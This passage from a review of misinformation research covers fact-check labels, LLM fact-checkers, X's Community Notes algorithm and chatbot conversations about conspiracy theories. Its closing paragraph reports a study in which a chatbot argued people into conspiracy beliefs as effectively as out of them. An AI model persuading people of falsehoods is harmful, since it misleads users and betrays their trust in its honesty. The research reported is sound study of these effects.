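Labels can also make people more suspicious in general. In experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* found that fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation could make people doubt true information as well as false. This is compatible with the implied truth effect, because people may become warier of news in general while still trusting an unlabelled story more when stories around it are labelled.

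Wrong labels do more direct harm. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites a study in which maliciously labelling authentic content made it less credible. Because there are so many true stories, even a very accurate detector would wrongly label some of them.

### Labels on sources in everyday browsing

Participants in laboratory studies see many false stories in a few minutes, unlike most people in real life. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) tested labels during ordinary browsing. In May and June 2020, the researchers paid a random group of Americans to install NewsGuard, a browser extension that rates news sites. It marked links in search results and social media feeds with a green shield for reliable sites and a red one for unreliable sites. The researchers surveyed 3,337 people and tracked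 the browsing of 968.

After about three weeks, the shields had not measurably changed which news sites people visited, how much they trusted the media, or whether they believed popular false claims about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The study was large enough to detect effects smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Most participants had little to improve, because more than 65% had visited no unreliable sites in the weeks before the experiment.

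The tenth of participants who read the least reliable news did seem to benefit. The average reliability score of the news they read rose by 5.4% while they had the extension, and by 8.6% in the two weeks after its free version ended. Aslett and colleagues think these people may have learned which sites to avoid. But this analysis was not part of their original plan and covers fewer than 100 people, so it needs repeating.

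The experiment doesn't show that labels on individual stories would also fail. A red shield means that a site is often unreliable, not that a particular story is false, so a reader could reasonably believe the story anyway.

*Fact-checking works* (2024), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, cites Meta reports that at least 53% of European users who are about to share a post on Facebook or Instagram decide not to when they see a fact-checker's warning. This figure probably exaggerates the warning's effect, because some people would have changed their minds at any extra screen. A fair test would show other users a screen with no verdict and count how many of them also decided not to share.

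### When a language model gives the verdict

AI fact-checkers can give reasons for their verdicts, but an early experiment found that they did not help readers tell true headlines from false ones. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5 under each headline, some saw human fact-checks, and some saw none. Human fact-checks increased the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks reduced it by 4.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

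The model was good at recognizing false headlines but poor at confirming true ones. The table shows how its verdicts affected the proportion of people who believed the headlines.

| Headlines | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | Not significant |
| True | Unsure | 13 | Not significant |
| True | False | 4 | −12.8 points |
| False | False | 18 | Not significant |
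| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.1 points |

People believed true headlines less when the model labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when it labeled them "unsure". The second result depends on only two headlines. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, counts "unsure" as a wrong answer and reports the model's accuracy as 52%.

The 18 correct "false" verdicts had no detectable effect, which is harder to explain. The human fact-checks also did little to reduce belief in false headlines, and helped mostly by increasing belief in true ones. So better accuracy on false headlines alone might not have improved the results.

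In another part of the experiment, people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdict. Those who looked believed more false headlines than those who did not, even when ChatGPT had correctly labeled them false. But looking may not have caused the difference, because people may have been more likely to check stories they already found believable.

Language models have improved a lot since then. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, which could search the web, in two experiments with 705 Americans. Participants rated how much they trusted eight political headlines, questioned a chatbot about each one, then rated the headlines again. The researchers set up one chatbot to use left-leaning news sources and express left-leaning views, and another to do the same on the right. Participants used both chatbots in the first experiment and chose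 one in the second.

This time, the verdicts lowered trust in false headlines and raised trust in true ones, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the participant's. Political differences weakened the effect only for true headlines that went against a participant's politics. Her trust in those headlines rose less if she also saw the chatbot as politically distant.

The study's design may partly explain these changes, since nobody rated the headlines a second time without using a chatbot. Bago and colleagues found that judging headlines again reduces belief in false ones. But that cannot easily explain why trust in true headlines rose, and it doesn't explain why wrong and inconclusive verdicts changed people's trust, as they had in the earlier experiment. Better models make fewer mistakes, but people still seem unable to tell which verdicts are wrong.

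### Does it matter that the verdict comes from an AI?

Readers who distrust journalists may be more willing to accept a warning from an AI. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) compared warnings attributed to an AI, fact-checkers, the platform and other users. All four lowered trust in false posts, and the AI warnings worked slightly better than the rest. The AI warnings' advantage was clearest among people with little trust in news organisations. However, an earlier study the paper cites found that fact-checkers' labels were better than AI labels at discouraging people from sharing false stories.

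Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, showed 1,000 people 21 political headlines. Some saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline's accuracy, and others saw a label from Ground News, a service that rates the political lean of news coverage. Despite the paper's title, the Ground News labels raised accuracy ratings slightly more than ChatGPT's assessments did. But ChatGPT's assessments affected political groups more evenly, while the Ground News labels persuaded conservatives less.

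People gave the highest ratings to headlines that ChatGPT called accurate and the lowest to those it called inaccurate. Hoq and colleagues take this as evidence that ChatGPT influenced the ratings, but the two groups contained different headlines, and those it called accurate may have been more believable anyway.

### Notes that need agreement from both sides

On X, formerly Twitter, ordinary users write and rate short corrections through a system called Community Notes. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The system estimates raters' viewpoints from how they rated earlier notes, not from questions about their politics.

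A simplified version of the calculation is:

predicted rating = *m* + *h* + *v* × *s*

Here, *m* is the average rating of all notes, *h* is how helpful this note is regardless of viewpoint, *v* is the rater's viewpoint, and *s* is how much the note appeals to one side. The full version also allows for raters who are generous or harsh with every note. The computer finds the values that best fit the actual ratings. Under the standard rule, a note appears if *h* is at least 0.40.

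Suppose that *m* is 0.30 and that there are two groups of raters, with viewpoints of +1 and −1.

| Invented note | Helpful to group +1 | Helpful to group −1 | *h* | *s* | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 95% | 15% | 0.25 | 0.40 | No |
| Widely accepted note | 75% | 75% | 0.45 | 0 | Yes |

If another thousand people from the first group rated the partisan note, its overall approval would rise, but *h* would hardly change. One side therefore can't get a note displayed just by outnumbering the other. But a correct note may never appear if one side refuses to accept it, which is most likely for the stories that partisans care about most.

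Community notes seem to discourage people from spreading false posts. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, compared the spread of posts that received notes with estimates of their spread without notes. After a note appeared, reposts were about 46% lower than estimated, but over a post's whole life they were only about 12% lower. This implies that roughly three-quarters of the reposting happened before the note appeared. The figures don't show how many readers changed their minds.

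Notes also explain why a post is misleading, which a simple label does not. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* found that people on both sides of politics trusted notes more than plain misinformation flags, mainly because of the explanations and not because they trusted other users more than experts.

### Asking Grok instead

X users can also ask Grok, a chatbot built into the platform, whether a post is true. *Asking Grok* (2026) found that people mainly use it to get information and verify claims, and that few of the posts they ask about have a public correction.

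*Fact-check?* (2026) compared the two systems on 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Nobody had written a note for 84.4% of these posts, and only 968 (3.3%) displayed one. Grok typically answered in 59 seconds. On posts that displayed a note, the note typically appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Only 5.7% of these posts had a note before anybody asked Grok.

Contributors also wrote 2,981 notes saying that posts were accurate, but X displayed none of them, because its rules exclude such notes. Readers therefore can't distinguish a post that contributors found accurate from one that nobody checked. Pennycook and colleagues removed this ambiguity with their "TRUE" stamps.

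Grok is much faster, but its answers don't have to satisfy people with opposing views. He and colleagues describe Grok as explicitly configured to give conservative responses, and Perplexity, another chatbot on X, as more neutral. They cite early research suggesting that Republicans tend to choose Grok over Perplexity. If so, people may practise selective exposure with fact-checkers, as they do with news. The arrival of these chatbots was associated with less use of Community Notes, but this doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the decline.

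AI can also write notes for human raters to judge. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that, in a trial on X, AI-written notes got higher helpfulness scores than human-written ones, even when the same raters scored both. This approach would produce more notes while still requiring raters to agree. But raters still need time to reach agreement, and a note they find helpful won't necessarily persuade someone who likes the false story.

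### Arguing with a chatbot

Unlike a label, a conversation can address a person's own reasons for believing a claim. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to change the participants' minds. A control group talked with it about something else.

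The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about a fifth on average, so someone who started out 80% confident would end up about 64% confident. The reduction had not faded after two months, which is unusual for a correction. However, most participants still leaned towards believing their theory afterwards.

Later experiments suggest that the conversations worked mainly because of the evidence the chatbot presented. The same researchers found that the effect disappeared when they told the chatbot to persuade people without using facts. In another study, the conversations worked about equally well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so people were probably not just deferring to a machine. These results fit the research on continued influence, in which detailed refutations worked better than bare denials. They also suggest that many people hold conspiracy beliefs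 partly because nobody has given them a good answer to the particular evidence that convinced them.

But chatbots can also persuade people of falsehoods. He and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Costello and others in which AI was "as effective at increasing conspiracy belief as decreasing it". Participants discussed a theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o that argued either for or against it. They rated the chatbot more favourably when it argued for the conspiracy. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. A second conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the beliefs the chatbot had created.
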